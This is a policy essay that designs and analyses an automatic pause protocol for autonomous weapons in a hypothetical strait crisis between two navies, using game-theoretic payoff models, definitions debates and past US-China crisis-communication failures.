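The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* applies the market model to war. It proposes an "escalation metric" that would combine measures such as growth in the number of combatants, the spread of fighting to new fronts and the variety of weapons in use. Arms treaties would require every military AI system to contain a circuit breaker. If the metric rose too quickly, the breakers would pause or scale back offensive action by autonomous weapons and by the software that advises commanders. Surveillance would continue so that commanders could still see what was happening.

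As acknowledged in the proposal, circuit breakers depend on central control, and combat has none. Putting a breaker inside every weapon would only partly solve this, because each side would still calculate the metric from its own sensors and maintain its own breakers. The suggested measures also seem too slow for the strait, because the number of combatants and fronts changes over hours or days, while two automated drone screens could finish fighting in minutes.

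An aggressor might also reach its goals without triggering the pause. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law suggests designing the metric to catch subtler aggression and letting defenders respond proportionately. It accepts that defenders may suffer short-term defeats, on the grounds that a skirmish would not become a wider war. But a government that expected to lose an island in the short term would be unlikely to sign the agreement.

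Other proposals deal with what happens after an accident, but would not switch anything off. *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* (Kahn, 2023) calls for an Autonomous Incidents Agreement that would give governments a procedure to follow and ways to back down. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes a similar agreement as a forum for sharing information.

Nobody seems to have published a complete pause protocol, so the following design for East and West is an illustration based on older agreements, market practice and the needs of the strait. Ideas taken from published proposals are cited.

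### Starting the pause

A leader could request a pause, an incident from an agreed list could start one, or software could start one when the fighting passes a threshold. A leader can use judgement and act before anyone has fired, for example after two drones collide. But leaders are slow compared with the weapons. In the strait, each side's systems launch three weapons for every two they detect, and a reply goes out every ten seconds, so 60 replies go out during a ten-minute telephone call.

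The weapons would run out long before that. Suppose the software rounds up, since it can't launch half a weapon. One mistaken shot then brings replies of 2, 3, 5, 8, 12, 18 and so on. If each side has 100 weapons ready, both will run out after 100 seconds. Leaders who began a call at the first shot would still be talking eight minutes later. A pause therefore has to begin before the firing does, or the governments have to agree in advance to let officers on the spot or the systems themselves start it.

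An agreed list of incidents would let duty officers start a pause without asking their governments. It might include a collision, a shot or the jamming of a control link. The list works best if both sides can see that a listed incident has happened. "Loss of a drone" would be a poor entry, because drones also crash in bad weather and the owner may be the only one to notice. A long list would trigger so many pauses that crews might stop taking them seriously, but a short one would miss accidents that nobody had foreseen.

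Of the three, only an automatic threshold can interrupt an exchange of fire already under way at this speed. Suppose the limit is ten weapons in a minute. A simple counter would trip at 30 seconds, after the reply of five brought the total to 11. Software that looked ahead, as the trading exchange's stop logic does, would hold back those five and leave the total at six. East can do this without knowing West's plans, because it only has to add its own next reply to the weapons already launched.

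The count has to be correct. If East's radar had missed one of West's three weapons, East would have counted five launched so far and prepared a reply of three. That would have brought its total to eight, within the limit, and East would have launched all three. A lower limit leaves more room for such errors but also starts more pauses over decoys and false radar tracks. East and West would probably have to revise the limit after using it. The first rules for market-wide trading halts used a fixed fall in index points, and Duffy recounts that the exchanges changed to percentages after the first real halt, in 1997.

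An enemy, or a third country that wants a war, might have reason to forge a message that can stop a rival's weapons. East and West could sign each message with a cryptographic code that only the sender can produce. They would also have to number and date the messages, or somebody could record a genuine one and broadcast it again later. Software can check a signature almost instantly. Requiring two officers to confirm each message by voice as well would protect better against stolen codes, but every ten seconds they took would allow another round.

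Jamming makes it harder to decide what a drone should do when it receives no signal. If it carries on as before, anyone who jams the channel can prevent a pause, but if it pauses, they can cause one. Pausing is probably safer for a patrol drone, because a needless pause does its owner little harm. A ship under missile attack could not accept that rule, because a pause would stop its automated defences.

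### What stops and what keeps running

A narrow pause is easier to accept, but it leaves other ways to fight. If it covers only armed drones within 20 kilometres of the middle of the strait, East can still fire from shore. A wider pause closes that gap but requires both governments to trust each other over many more weapons, most of them harder to watch. East and West could start with every automated weapon that can reach the other side's forces in the strait, except close-in guns that can hit only what is coming at them.

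The pause should also cover jamming, which could make drones switch to autonomous operation while both governments are trying to restore human control. In its 2024 report, CNAS recommends that the United States and China avoid blinding each other's uncrewed craft or interfering with their control systems. Radars and cameras should stay on, because each side needs them to check that the other has stopped.

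One reason not to switch an air defence off during a pause is that it could no longer detect or fire at targets, and its crew would need time to restart it. A defence that has returned to requiring human approval to fire still tracks and recommends targets.

Whether a ship's defences fire automatically or wait for human approval could decide whether the ship survives. Suppose a missile flying at 300 metres a second appears on radar 20 kilometres away and will arrive in 67 seconds. Each defensive shot takes 15 seconds and has a 70% chance of hitting, regardless of whether earlier shots missed. The first shot goes out after 5 seconds in automatic mode and after 25 seconds with human approval.

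| Mode | Shots before impact | Chance that the missile gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 4 | 0.8% |
| Human approval | 2 | 9% |
| Off | 0 | 100% |

These numbers are invented, and human approval would look worse if several missiles arrived together. Even so, a navy might accept a 9% risk for half an hour to avoid a war, though none would accept certain destruction if someone cheated. A mixed setting could lower the risk further by keeping the defence automatic against missiles and requiring an officer's approval for everything else, including drones that have not fired. But West couldn't verify that setting without boarding the ship, and a radar can mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile, as the Patriot's did in Iraq.

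Drones need a different fallback mode, which is to fly home. A drone that holds its fire but stays where it is can start shooting again in seconds, and its owner keeps the position. Flying home gives up both advantages, but the other side can see the drone leave.

### How long it lasts and how each side knows

Market pauses last from five seconds to the rest of the day, depending on who has to act. Five seconds were enough for traders and their software to place new orders. A government would need longer, because it has to find out which weapon fired and why, reach the right person on the other side, and explain. If those steps take 20 minutes, a ten-minute pause would be too short. A pause of several days would leave plenty of time to talk, but it would also give both sides time to move ships into better positions, and their defences would be slower throughout.

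For the strait, a pause of 30 minutes with one extension of the same length seems reasonable. Both sides would have to time the end of the pause by the same clock, because if their clocks differed by 20 seconds, one side's weapons would return to automatic mode two rounds before the other's.

Each side will also want to know that the other has stopped. No exchange of messages over an unreliable link can make two parties certain that they will act together. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem. If West confirms East's message, West can't be sure that its confirmation arrived. East can confirm the confirmation, but then East has the same doubt, and so on without end.

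East and West can still make failure unlikely by repeating messages. If a message has a 20% chance of getting lost, sending it five times cuts the chance of losing every copy to 0.03%. This assumes that losses are random, and deliberate jamming could stop all five. The rules should therefore not make either side wait for confirmation before it stops firing. East would stop as soon as it had sent its message, and West as soon as it had checked that message. The side that stops first may then be fired on for a round or two without firing back. If it waited, both sides would keep firing while the messages travelled.

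A confirmation also proves only that somebody sent it. The drones' movements are better evidence, because West can see on radar whether East's drones have turned back.

### Signals for craft with nobody aboard

A drone has no captain to answer a radio call, so the two sides would have to agree on other signals. The 2024 CNAS report recommends standard signals for uncrewed aircraft and vessels, where feasible radio frequencies on which crewed ships can reach them, and a way to show that an owner has lost control of one. Shugart, a retired American submarine officer, describes this last signal as telling the other side that a craft has "gone rogue". Existing agreements between the United States and China specify how ships should communicate, but he warns that uncrewed craft may lack equipment for the usual frequencies.

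Neither text explains how a rogue signal would fit into a pause. The craft could send it automatically when it loses its link, but a craft with faulty software may not detect the fault. Alternatively, its owner could announce the loss over an incident channel, which the United States and China have also discussed. An announcement by the owner covers more kinds of failure but takes longer.

The two sides would then need a rule about what West may do with East's rogue drone. If West may shoot it down, East loses an expensive machine and perhaps its secrets. If West has to leave it alone, East could make a deliberate attack and call it an accident. A possible compromise would let West destroy the drone only if it came within a set distance of a crewed ship or aircraft.

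During a pause, each drone could also show a light and broadcast its identity and position, which the other side could check against its own radar. West would know from the light that the drone or its owner had received the message, but not whether the drone needed human approval to fire.

The agreement should name the types of craft it covers. Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* reports that legal scholars disagree about whether an uncrewed craft is a "vessel", so if the agreement used only that word, two navies could discover during a pause that they interpret it differently.

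Unlike a pause, good signals are useful even if only one side adopts them, and a navy would give up much less by adopting them alone than by holding its fire alone. In a tabletop exercise run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution, experts played out a South China Sea crisis set in about 2030, with large uncrewed forces on both sides. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* reports their conclusion that the United States and its allies should follow rules for such signals whether or not China does. Shugart, who convened the exercise, argued that America would give up little, because it would probably program its craft to behave that way anyway.

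### Self-defence and switching back on

No navy will agree to let itself be hit, so every pause needs an exception for self-defence. But the escalation in the strait consists almost entirely of acts of self-defence, so a broad exception would let it continue despite the pause.

East and West could limit the exception to weapons already on their way. A ship could shoot down an incoming missile but could not fire at the drone that launched it. The defenders' shots would have to fall short of the other side's forces, so that its sensors didn't register them as a new attack. But an attacker could then keep launching without losing its launchers. A captain would accept that for one or two stray shots but not for 20, so the exception needs a limit on the number of shots, after which the pause lapses.

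The proportionate response suggested by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law would not be enough to end this kind of exchange, because the firing dies down only if replies are, on average, smaller than the attacks they answer.

The rules CNAS proposes for uncrewed craft would let either country suspend them at any time, or declare craft exempt for as long as required, except from the ban on carrying nuclear weapons. That probably makes the rules easier to sign. A pause could include the same right but require notice. If East could leave without warning, West would have to stay ready for that throughout the half hour.

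The pause could end automatically, by agreement, or after notice from one side. An automatic end needs no further talks, but both sides know in advance when automated fire will resume, and each may worry that the other will strike first at that moment. If resuming requires agreement, one side can keep the other's weapons paused by refusing to talk. Requiring only notice avoids both problems, although during a tense half hour the other side may see the notice as a threat.

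Futures exchanges make reopening after some halts less abrupt by publishing an indicative price, an estimate of where trading will reopen. In the strait, each side could similarly announce, before the pause ends, which settings it will return to and in what order. For example, drones might need human approval for another day after other weapons have returned to normal.

### The strait, minute by minute

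Suppose East and West have agreed on the automatic limit of ten weapons a minute, a 30-minute pause, signed messages, and human approval for armed drones. Close-in guns are exempt. The table shows what would happen after one mistaken shot.

| Time after the first shot | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 s | A Western drone fires one weapon by mistake |
| 10 s | East's systems launch two |
| 20 s | West's systems launch three |
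| 30 s | East's software calculates that five more would pass the limit, holds them and sends a pause message. East's close-in guns keep firing at the three weapons in the air |
| 35 s | West's software checks the signature, holds its fire and replies |
| 40 s | Armed drones on both sides turn away and show the agreed light |
| 2 min | Western officers establish which drone fired first and that nobody ordered it |
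| 4 min | The two duty officers speak |
| 10 to 20 min | The leaders hold their ten-minute call |
| 25 min | Each side announces the settings it will return to |
| 30 min | The pause ends, but drones need human approval for another day |

Within 40 seconds of the first shot, software starts the pause and turns the drones away. People make the later decisions, including whether to end the pause. A government could therefore let software start a pause without also letting it end one.

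The sequence could break down at several points. If West's reply didn't arrive, East would be holding its fire without knowing whether West had stopped. East might have agreed beforehand to wait 20 seconds, long enough for two more rounds, before it could leave the pause. One Western drone might also have lost its link and fire again at 50 seconds. If a single shot ended the pause, that faulty drone would restart the exchange, but if the rules allowed two stray shots, the pause would hold while East's guns dealt with them.

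### On request, automatic or standing

The pause in the timeline starts automatically. East and West could instead rely on requests for a pause, or adopt a standing slow mode, in which people approve every automated reply for as long as a crisis lasts. The table compares what each option would achieve in the ten minutes after a mistaken shot, assuming that approval takes five minutes.

| | Pause on request | Automatic pause | Standing slow mode |
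|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it | A message from a leader or duty officer | A count of weapons | A declaration when tension rises |
| Weapons launched in ten minutes | 200, if the leaders start talking at the first shot | 6 | 6, if officers approve every reply |
| What can go wrong | The message comes too late | Sensors miscount, or someone triggers it on purpose | Defences stay slower for weeks |

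A request can still prevent a fight if somebody makes it early. After a morning collision, for example, two duty officers could switch the drones to human approval before anything had fired. A pause by request is also the simplest kind to set up, since the two states need to agree on a communication line and on what a request means, but don't need to change any weapon software.

The automatic pause protects against accidents that nobody foresaw, but it is the hardest to build, because its makers would have to test two secret systems together to know that both would stop. East and West might run this test with simulators that exchange only pause messages. A government could deliberately trip the limit or request a pause to gain time for an attack.

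The slow mode does as well as the automatic pause in the table. The count also leaves out the chance that an officer who has five minutes to look at a reply may refuse to approve it, which would stop the exchange at one weapon. The slow mode doesn't depend on counting shots correctly or on a message getting through. But a crisis can last for weeks, and the longer it lasts, the more tempted a commander will be to return to automatic mode in case the other side has secretly done so.

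Shugart describes a version that avoids this last problem. In a crisis, either military could announce areas where its uncrewed craft would operate unarmed. He doubts the two countries would ever agree on permanent areas, but a temporary one would be a smaller commitment, and a rival can sometimes see whether a drone is carrying missiles. He also warns that both sides may set such measures aside in a full-blown crisis, because they may want to use uncrewed craft to apply pressure without risking lives. An area announced early, while the drones are still more useful for watching than for threatening, would have a better chance of lasting.

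## Why would an adversary refuse a pause or break one?

In the strait timeline, firing stops after six weapons because both navies do what they promised. But before East or West holds its fire, its commanders have to consider what happens if the other side keeps shooting.

### A model of the choice

Game theorists describe a choice like this with payoffs, numbers that show how good or bad each outcome is for one side. East's payoff is R if both sides pause, P if neither does, S if only East does, and T if only West does. S is lower than P because pausing alone leaves East more exposed than a clash in which both sides are firing. The numbers here are invented.

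| | West pauses | West keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| East pauses | R = 0 | S = −10 |
| East keeps running | T = −1 | P = −4 |

T is slightly worse than R because East's weapons would keep firing at a force that had stopped, and West would soon start again.

Let p be the chance that West pauses. If East pauses, its average payoff is pR + (1 − p)S. If it keeps running, its average payoff is pT + (1 − p)P. As long as R is greater than T, pausing is at least as good when

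p ≥ (P − S) ÷ ((P − S) + (R − T)).

P − S is what East loses by pausing when West doesn't, and R − T is what it gains by pausing when West does. With the payoffs above, the threshold is 6 ÷ (6 + 1), or 86%, so East should pause only if it is at least 86% sure that West will too. If S, East's payoff from pausing alone, is −5 instead of −10, the threshold falls to 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 50%.

| Payoff for pausing alone (S) | Threshold if T = −1 | Threshold if T = −3 | Threshold if T = +1 |
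|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 86% | 67% | East never pauses |
| −7 | 75% | 50% | East never pauses |
| −5 | 50% | 25% | East never pauses |

The value of S depends largely on the fallback mode. In the earlier missile example, an incoming missile was certain to hit a ship whose defences were off, but had only a 9% chance of hitting if an officer had to approve each shot. East can improve its fallback mode on its own, through engineering and training, whatever it thinks of West.

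Suppose East thinks there is a 70% chance that West will pause. With the poor fallback mode, S is −10. Pausing then gives East an average of −3 and running gives it −1.9, so it keeps running. With a safe fallback mode, S is −5 and pausing gives East −1.5, so it pauses even though it trusts West no more than before. To get the same result with the poor fallback mode, West would have to raise East's confidence from 70% to 86%, probably in the middle of a crisis.

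A crisis can make East less willing to pause in two ways. If an attack looks likely, pausing alone becomes more dangerous, which raises the threshold to 94% at S = −20. East will probably also be less sure that West would pause.

Unreliable communications have a similar effect. If East's pause message has a 20% chance of getting lost, West will pause only 80% of the time, even if it is certain to obey any message it receives. That is below the 86% threshold. Sending the message five times solves this problem unless someone is jamming the link.

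Both sides can also want a pause and still not get one, because East's estimate of p depends on what it thinks West believes about East. If East suspects that West distrusts it, East has reason to expect West to keep running, and therefore has reason to keep running itself.

### Attacking during a pause

If T exceeds R, East does better by keeping its automated forces running whether or not West pauses, so no level of trust will make it pause. A government that plans to seize an island might be in this position, because during a pause its rival's drones are flying home and its rival's air defences can't fire until officers approve each shot.

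The agreement could make cheating less attractive by making it easier to detect. Suppose T is +3, but West has a 50% chance of noticing that East is still running, and East loses 10 if caught. East then gets 3 − 5 = −2 on average, which is below R, so a pause becomes possible again. If S is −5, the threshold is 33%. This works only if East cares about the penalty, and a government that has already chosen war may not.

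Such a government could also attack if there were no pause. The pause adds to the danger only by slowing the defence, so its designers should focus on limiting that delay. This is why the pause leaves close-in guns in automatic mode, keeps radars on, and lets a side withdraw after more than a couple of stray shots.

East might also use the half hour to improve its position. A warship at 30 knots covers about 28 kilometres in 30 minutes, more than the width of some straits. The two sides could agree that no ship may move closer to the other's forces during a pause, and each could check this by radar. But they could not check whether crews were reloading launchers or changing software below deck. The Soviet Union similarly used the nuclear test moratorium to improve its position.

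A pause gives both sides the same half hour, but the losing side usually needs it more. If West has 80 weapons left and East has 10, East will welcome time to reload and West will not want to give it. A pause is easier to accept before either side has gained an advantage, which is another argument for a low automatic limit.

### Pauses started on purpose

A rival could also abuse pauses by starting them whenever it suited. In the design for the strait, drones need human approval for another day after other weapons have returned to normal. If East provoked one pause a day, it could keep West's drones in that slower mode for months. East's drones would be slower too, but East might not mind if it relied more on crewed ships.

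Provoking a pause would also be an easy way for East to gather intelligence. It could see which of West's craft turned back, how many seconds they took, and whether any failed to receive the message. After a few tries, East would know a good deal about West's radio links.

A quota could limit each side to perhaps three pause requests a month, with any further request needing the other side's consent. A quota on automatic pauses would be more dangerous, because a real accident could happen just after it had run out. Yet in the strait a single shot triggers the automatic pause, so a side could fire deliberately and call it a mistake. Sealed records might show whether a person had ordered the shot, but not whether an engineer had secretly programmed the drone to fire.

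The two sides could instead penalize whichever one fired first, whatever the reason. The side whose weapon started the exchange might have to keep its armed drones ashore for a week. Provoking a pause would then hurt the provoker more than its rival. The rule would also punish accidents, which would be unfair but would give both navies a reason to test their drones carefully. They would still have to agree on who fired first, and their radar records might differ.

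### When one side depends more on its machines

The two sides may have different payoffs. Suppose East would lose 10 by pausing alone, because it has few crewed ships and depends on its drones, while West would lose only 5. If each thinks there is a 70% chance that the other will pause, West is willing to pause because its threshold is 50%, but East is not because its threshold is 86%. West has therefore overestimated the chance that East will pause. If West realizes this, it will not pause either, so the side more dependent on drones decides whether a pause happens.

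A pause can weaken one side much more than the other. Ukraine had fewer tanks, guns and aircraft than Russia and turned to cheap drones, which by one estimate cause about 70% of Russian casualties, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). A pause that covered only drones would have taken away much of Ukraine's strength and left most of Russia's artillery firing. The war differs from a peacetime encounter between two navies, but a state in Ukraine's position would have good reason to refuse such a pause.

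The United States and China may each fear that a rule will fix the other's advantage in place, because they have different strengths in AI. The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground*, an opinion article by Mathew Jie Sheng Yeo and Hyeyoon Jeong, cites the American analyst Gregory Allen, who told Congress that the United States has abundant data from military operations for training AI. China has few military applications to draw on but is ahead in adopting AI across its society.

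Yeo and Jeong use this to help explain why China was reluctant in 2024 to promise to keep AI out of nuclear command. The United States had already declared in 2022 that people would make every critical decision about using nuclear weapons. China could feel that Washington was asking for a concession in return for a commitment the United States had already made. American limits on chip sales may also have led Beijing to demand more. They judged a formal agreement highly implausible, although Presidents Biden and Xi later reached an informal understanding on keeping AI out of nuclear command.

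Setting an example may be a poor way for a state to start a pause, because the state can no longer trade restraint it has already adopted.

Yeo and Jeong suggest that rivals exchange different promises. For example, the United States could accept full human control over nuclear targeting, while China could require human involvement in the final decision. In the strait, East could pause its armed drones if West moved its crewed warships 30 kilometres back. The two sides would have to agree on how much each concession was worth, which is harder than agreeing to do the same thing. But the result could suit both better than an equal rule that only one of them could accept.

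The weaker side may also fear that openness helps the stronger one. Any inspection trades some security for transparency, and a state with fewer weapons has less to fall back on if its rival learns how to defeat them. In her reply to Sisson, Xiao writes that China sees American export controls and investment screening as efforts to contain its AI development and preserve American dominance. A Chinese official who believes that may see a request for data about drones as another such effort.

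Turkey, like China, wants to protect its software. At UN talks in September 2026, it put on record that nothing in the group's report should require states to share source code or training data, according to an automatic United Nations transcript.

A pause needs less disclosure than a limit on numbers. West can see East's drones in the strait turn around without knowing how many drones East owns. The most sensitive parts of the bargain are the mode of the air defences and the software that counts weapons. The two sides could leave those out of a first agreement and pause only their drones.

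### Allies and other forces nearby

A pause between two navies doesn't bind anyone else in the strait. Suppose East puts the chance that West will pause at 90%, above the 86% it needs in order to pause. West then invites two allies to send ships with automated weapons, and East thinks each ally is also 90% likely to pause. If the three decide independently, the chance that all of them pause is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%. That is below 86%, so East should keep its automated forces running.

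West could restore the 90% by putting its allies' automated weapons in the strait under a single commander who can pause them all, or by asking the allies to keep those weapons away. Neither is easy. An ally that has placed its ships under West's command will want to know in advance when West might order those ships to hold their fire. If the ally learned of the agreement only when the pause began, it could reasonably think that West had bargained away the ally's defence. A pause limited to the strait would not affect the ally's defences at home.

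A state on neither side is harder to deal with. It might fire a drone into the strait by accident, or to start a war between the other two. East and West may not know whose drone it was, especially if all three buy similar parts. They could agree that an unidentified shot never ends a pause by itself and that either side may defend itself against the weapon. The nuclear test moratorium is an encouraging precedent, because it continued for a year and a half after France tested its first bomb.

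Other countries could also make an agreement easier to reach. Muhammad Amir, a doctoral researcher, argues in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* (Australian Institute of International Affairs) that middle powers such as Australia can draft standards that rivals would not propose to each other directly. East may accept a list of triggers more easily from a third country than from West, because East will not seem to have given in.

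### What counts as an autonomous weapon?

East and West might sign a pause on "autonomous weapons" and discover during a crisis that they meant different things by the term. One government could then leave its air defences running in good faith while the other accused it of cheating.

China's criteria for an unacceptable weapon would allow many autonomous weapons. Its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) proposes a ban only on weapons that have all five features it lists, including being impossible to stop and learning in ways that exceed human expectations, though it describes the list as not exhaustive. Some other states that also want to ban some weapons and regulate the rest draw the line differently, according to *CCW Report vol 10 no 6* from Reaching Critical Will, a group that follows the UN talks.

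Hardly any military would want a weapon that keeps learning in the field. The draft paper *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) argues that such a system almost certainly could not pass the testing that armed forces need before they use it. The paper objects to definitions that include this kind of learning because they settle the argument in advance. China would therefore give up very little under a ban on its own terms, and a pause on the same terms would probably not switch off any weapons.

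Democracies have used narrow definitions too. Lundgren and Wood describe British doctrine from 2017, under which an autonomous system had to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". In the same document, Britain declared that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any, although Royal Navy ships carried the Phalanx at the time. Britain has since softened the definition.

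In September 2026 the UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, which includes the United States, China and Russia, agreed on a much broader description. Lundgren and Wood quote it as covering a system "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" and killing people in the process without its operator intervening. According to a second United Nations transcript, the group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The group's earlier draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), already stated that a weapon could belong to the category even if a person had set its target parameters.

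Before the group adopted the report, the chairman explained that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole description, so a weapon's purpose and main function don't matter. He also said that a particular formation officers have chosen to attack is a specific group of targets, but that a weapon still counts as autonomous if officers name only a class, such as tanks, and the system decides which ones to hit.

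Lundgren and Wood find this description too broad, because an air defence that fires only at missiles can still kill people when the debris falls on a town. It is also a poor basis for a pause, because a pause protocol has to distinguish a gun's automatic mode from its manual mode. A gun that can fire automatically keeps that capability after the crew switches it to manual, so it would seem to count as autonomous in both modes. China's criteria have the same problem, because under them the gun would not count as autonomous in either mode.

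The United States and China don't even share a vocabulary for human control. Jeong and Yeo report in *Preventing Blind Trust* that American and Chinese experts in unofficial talks have tried to write a joint glossary of AI terms but have not finished one. The Chinese side has begun to explain what it means by "meaningful human control", a phrase that doesn't appear in the American terminology.

East and West could avoid most of this by not defining autonomous weapons. Their agreement could list the types of craft and launcher it covers and say that no covered weapon will launch during a pause unless a person has ordered that launch. Chinese and American diplomats could both sign that without changing their minds about the word "autonomous". This fits the approach of Lundgren and Wood, who want a simple base definition to which people add the details each purpose requires.

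The list would also have to cover software used only in command posts. CSIS points out that such software can combine sensor data, assign targets and decide when to strike. If East paused its drones but let a program on shore choose targets for missile crews who approved each one in two seconds, it would technically have kept its promise but lost most of the pause's benefit.

A broader treaty is unlikely to settle these questions soon, but two navies can make their own agreement without waiting for one. In November 2026 a UN conference in Geneva agreed only to work on a possible accord by 2028, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. The conference decides by consensus, so any one country can block a text.

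### Pressure at home

Even if the two governments find wording they both accept, they may still face armed forces that want more automation and have large budgets to pay for it. On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which a four-star officer will lead. The United States has 11 such combatant commands and last created one, Space Command, in 2019.

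The new command is meant to spread drones and robots throughout the American military. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) quotes Hegseth's reason: "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it." Officers, engineers and companies will develop systems together in rapid cycles under a preparatory effort called Project Agincourt. The Pentagon plans to test these systems in exercises and, when possible, in combat, then buy more of those that do well. It will also create new careers for specialists in autonomous warfare.

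A lot of money is involved. The law blog Inside Government Contracts reports that the Pentagon asked for about $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in the 2027 fiscal year. That is roughly 240 times the group's previous funding of about $226 million. All the budget lines for drones and defences against them come to nearly $74 billion.

*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets a short timetable. It calls for the Pentagon to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January and for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't act.

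Congress publicly proposed a similar command first. In June, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026) reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee had included one in its version of the annual defence bill. By December, support for the command in that bill looked weak, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

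If the command opens, it will give hundreds of officers and many companies a reason to oppose limits on the systems they build. Rapid development cycles would also make a pause harder to maintain. A software update might break a fallback mode that used to work, and an agreement that lists drone types could be out of date within months. A Chinese planner who reads about the budget request is likely to recommend more automation in response.

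But the announcement was mostly about buying weapons and getting them to the troops quickly. It did not settle who approves a shot, and a military could buy a million drones that fire only when ordered to. One headquarters responsible for drones across all the services might even make a pause easier to arrange, because it could require the same fallback mode and pause signal in everything it bought. Building these into a new drone is much cheaper than adding them later.

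Hegseth also wants large numbers of cheap drones alongside expensive weapons. In the payoff model, a side that can tolerate losing its drones has less to fear from pausing them when its rival does not. A navy with 5,000 cheap drones might risk 50 of them on its rival's promise to pause, while a navy with only a few expensive drones might not.

### Calls that nobody answered

A pause that starts with a telephone call also requires the other side to answer, and the record between China and the United States is poor. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

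On 1 April 2001 a US Navy EP-3 surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided about 110 kilometres from the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American aircraft made an emergency landing on the island. American diplomats struggled for hours to reach Chinese officials with the authority to discuss the incident. The two militaries had signed a maritime safety agreement three years earlier, but it set up regular meetings and no working emergency line. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days, until the United States sent a letter saying it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for landing without permission.

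In March 2022 India accidentally launched a cruise missile that flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed without killing anyone. The two armies have a hotline, and Pakistan complained that India had not used it. India did not publicly acknowledge the launch until two days later, after Pakistan had announced it, and blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance. It later dismissed three air force officers for not following procedure. The missile carried no warhead, but Pakistan could not have known this while it was in the air.

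That August, China cancelled several sets of military talks after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, including talks between regional commanders and regular meetings on safety at sea. The two presidents did not agree to restore military contacts until November 2023. Because China closed the channels to express its anger, they were unavailable when relations were tense and the risk of an accident was probably higher.

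In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Shortly afterwards the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart. China declined, although the line seems to have been working. Its defence ministry later said it had refused because the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

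Better equipment would have done little in most of these cases, because officials lacked the authority to speak, kept quiet about their own mistake, or refused to talk in order to send a message. A government that sees a telephone call as a favour to its rival will refuse one in a crisis.

Duty officers might be more reliable than ministers, because a conversation between two lieutenant commanders does not look like a political concession. The navies could speak on the line every day, so that each side would quickly recognize silence as a sign that something was wrong. An automatic pause could start without a conversation, but the two sides would still have to talk to learn much about what had happened. They should also agree in advance on what to do if nobody answers, because if an unanswered call changes nothing, either side can avoid a pause by not answering.

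In September 2026, the United States proposed to China a system for reporting AI incidents. Sun Chenghao told The Straits Times that the system would not require the two countries to trust each other first, only to admit that they share some vulnerabilities. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, thought they could easily set up such a system but questioned whether they would use it effectively. His doubt is reasonable given what happened in 2001 and 2023.

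### Should each side simply limit its own systems?

If rivals are so likely to refuse or break a pause, perhaps each should restrain its own machines without waiting for the other. Amir makes this argument about halting AI development, but it also applies to pauses in military operations. He writes that a freeze requires each side to give up an advantage today on trust, and fails as soon as one suspects the other of cheating. He prefers limits that benefit a state regardless of what its rival does. The first is that a person must authorise any lethal force, because a military whose own systems can escalate without permission "endangers itself first". The second is a direct line for crises.

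In the payoff model, Amir's claim means that restraint is better than running whether or not the other side is restrained, so R exceeds T and S exceeds P. East would then need no confidence in West. The claim is plausible for some weapons, such as patrol drones. A drone that fires by mistake could start a war, while East loses little if a drone is shot down waiting for an order, so East is probably better off making it wait. The claim is much less plausible for a ship's defences. With the earlier numbers, a missile had a 0.8% chance of getting through in automatic mode and a 9% chance with human approval, so a captain who expects an attack will not agree that requiring approval is better whatever the enemy does.

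East can also prevent much of the spiral in the strait by limiting its own forces unilaterally. The exchange shrinks if East replies weakly enough, but how weakly depends on West's setting. If West secretly raised its setting from 1.5 to 3, East's limit would fall from two-thirds of each blow to one-third. Because East doesn't know West's setting, its only safe choice is to remove automatic replies. The exchange would then end after West's first shot, or after West's reply to a mistaken shot by East. However, East's forces would sometimes take a hit without answering, and West might learn that it could hit them safely.

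Some dangers remain however careful East is. Suppose an uncrewed boat from East meets one from West head-on, and both are programmed to avoid a collision. If East's boat turns to its right and West's turns to its left, they move towards the same side and collide. Either rule would be safe if both boats followed it. Ships already have an international rule that both turn right, but rivals have no such rule for how their armed drones should react to each other's warnings.

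Jamming is a harder case. East could program its drones to fly home when they lose their radio link, so that they never fight without human control. But West could then clear the strait of East's drones whenever it liked by jamming them. If East instead programmed them to carry on, West's jamming would leave armed drones flying without human control. East can avoid either problem on its own, but to avoid both it needs West to promise not to jam.

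A crisis line also needs both sides to take part, so one side can't enforce Amir's second limit alone. The United States was ready to talk in February 2023, but that made no difference. Even if East restrains its drones perfectly, West may mistake an accident for an attack because it can't see that restraint.

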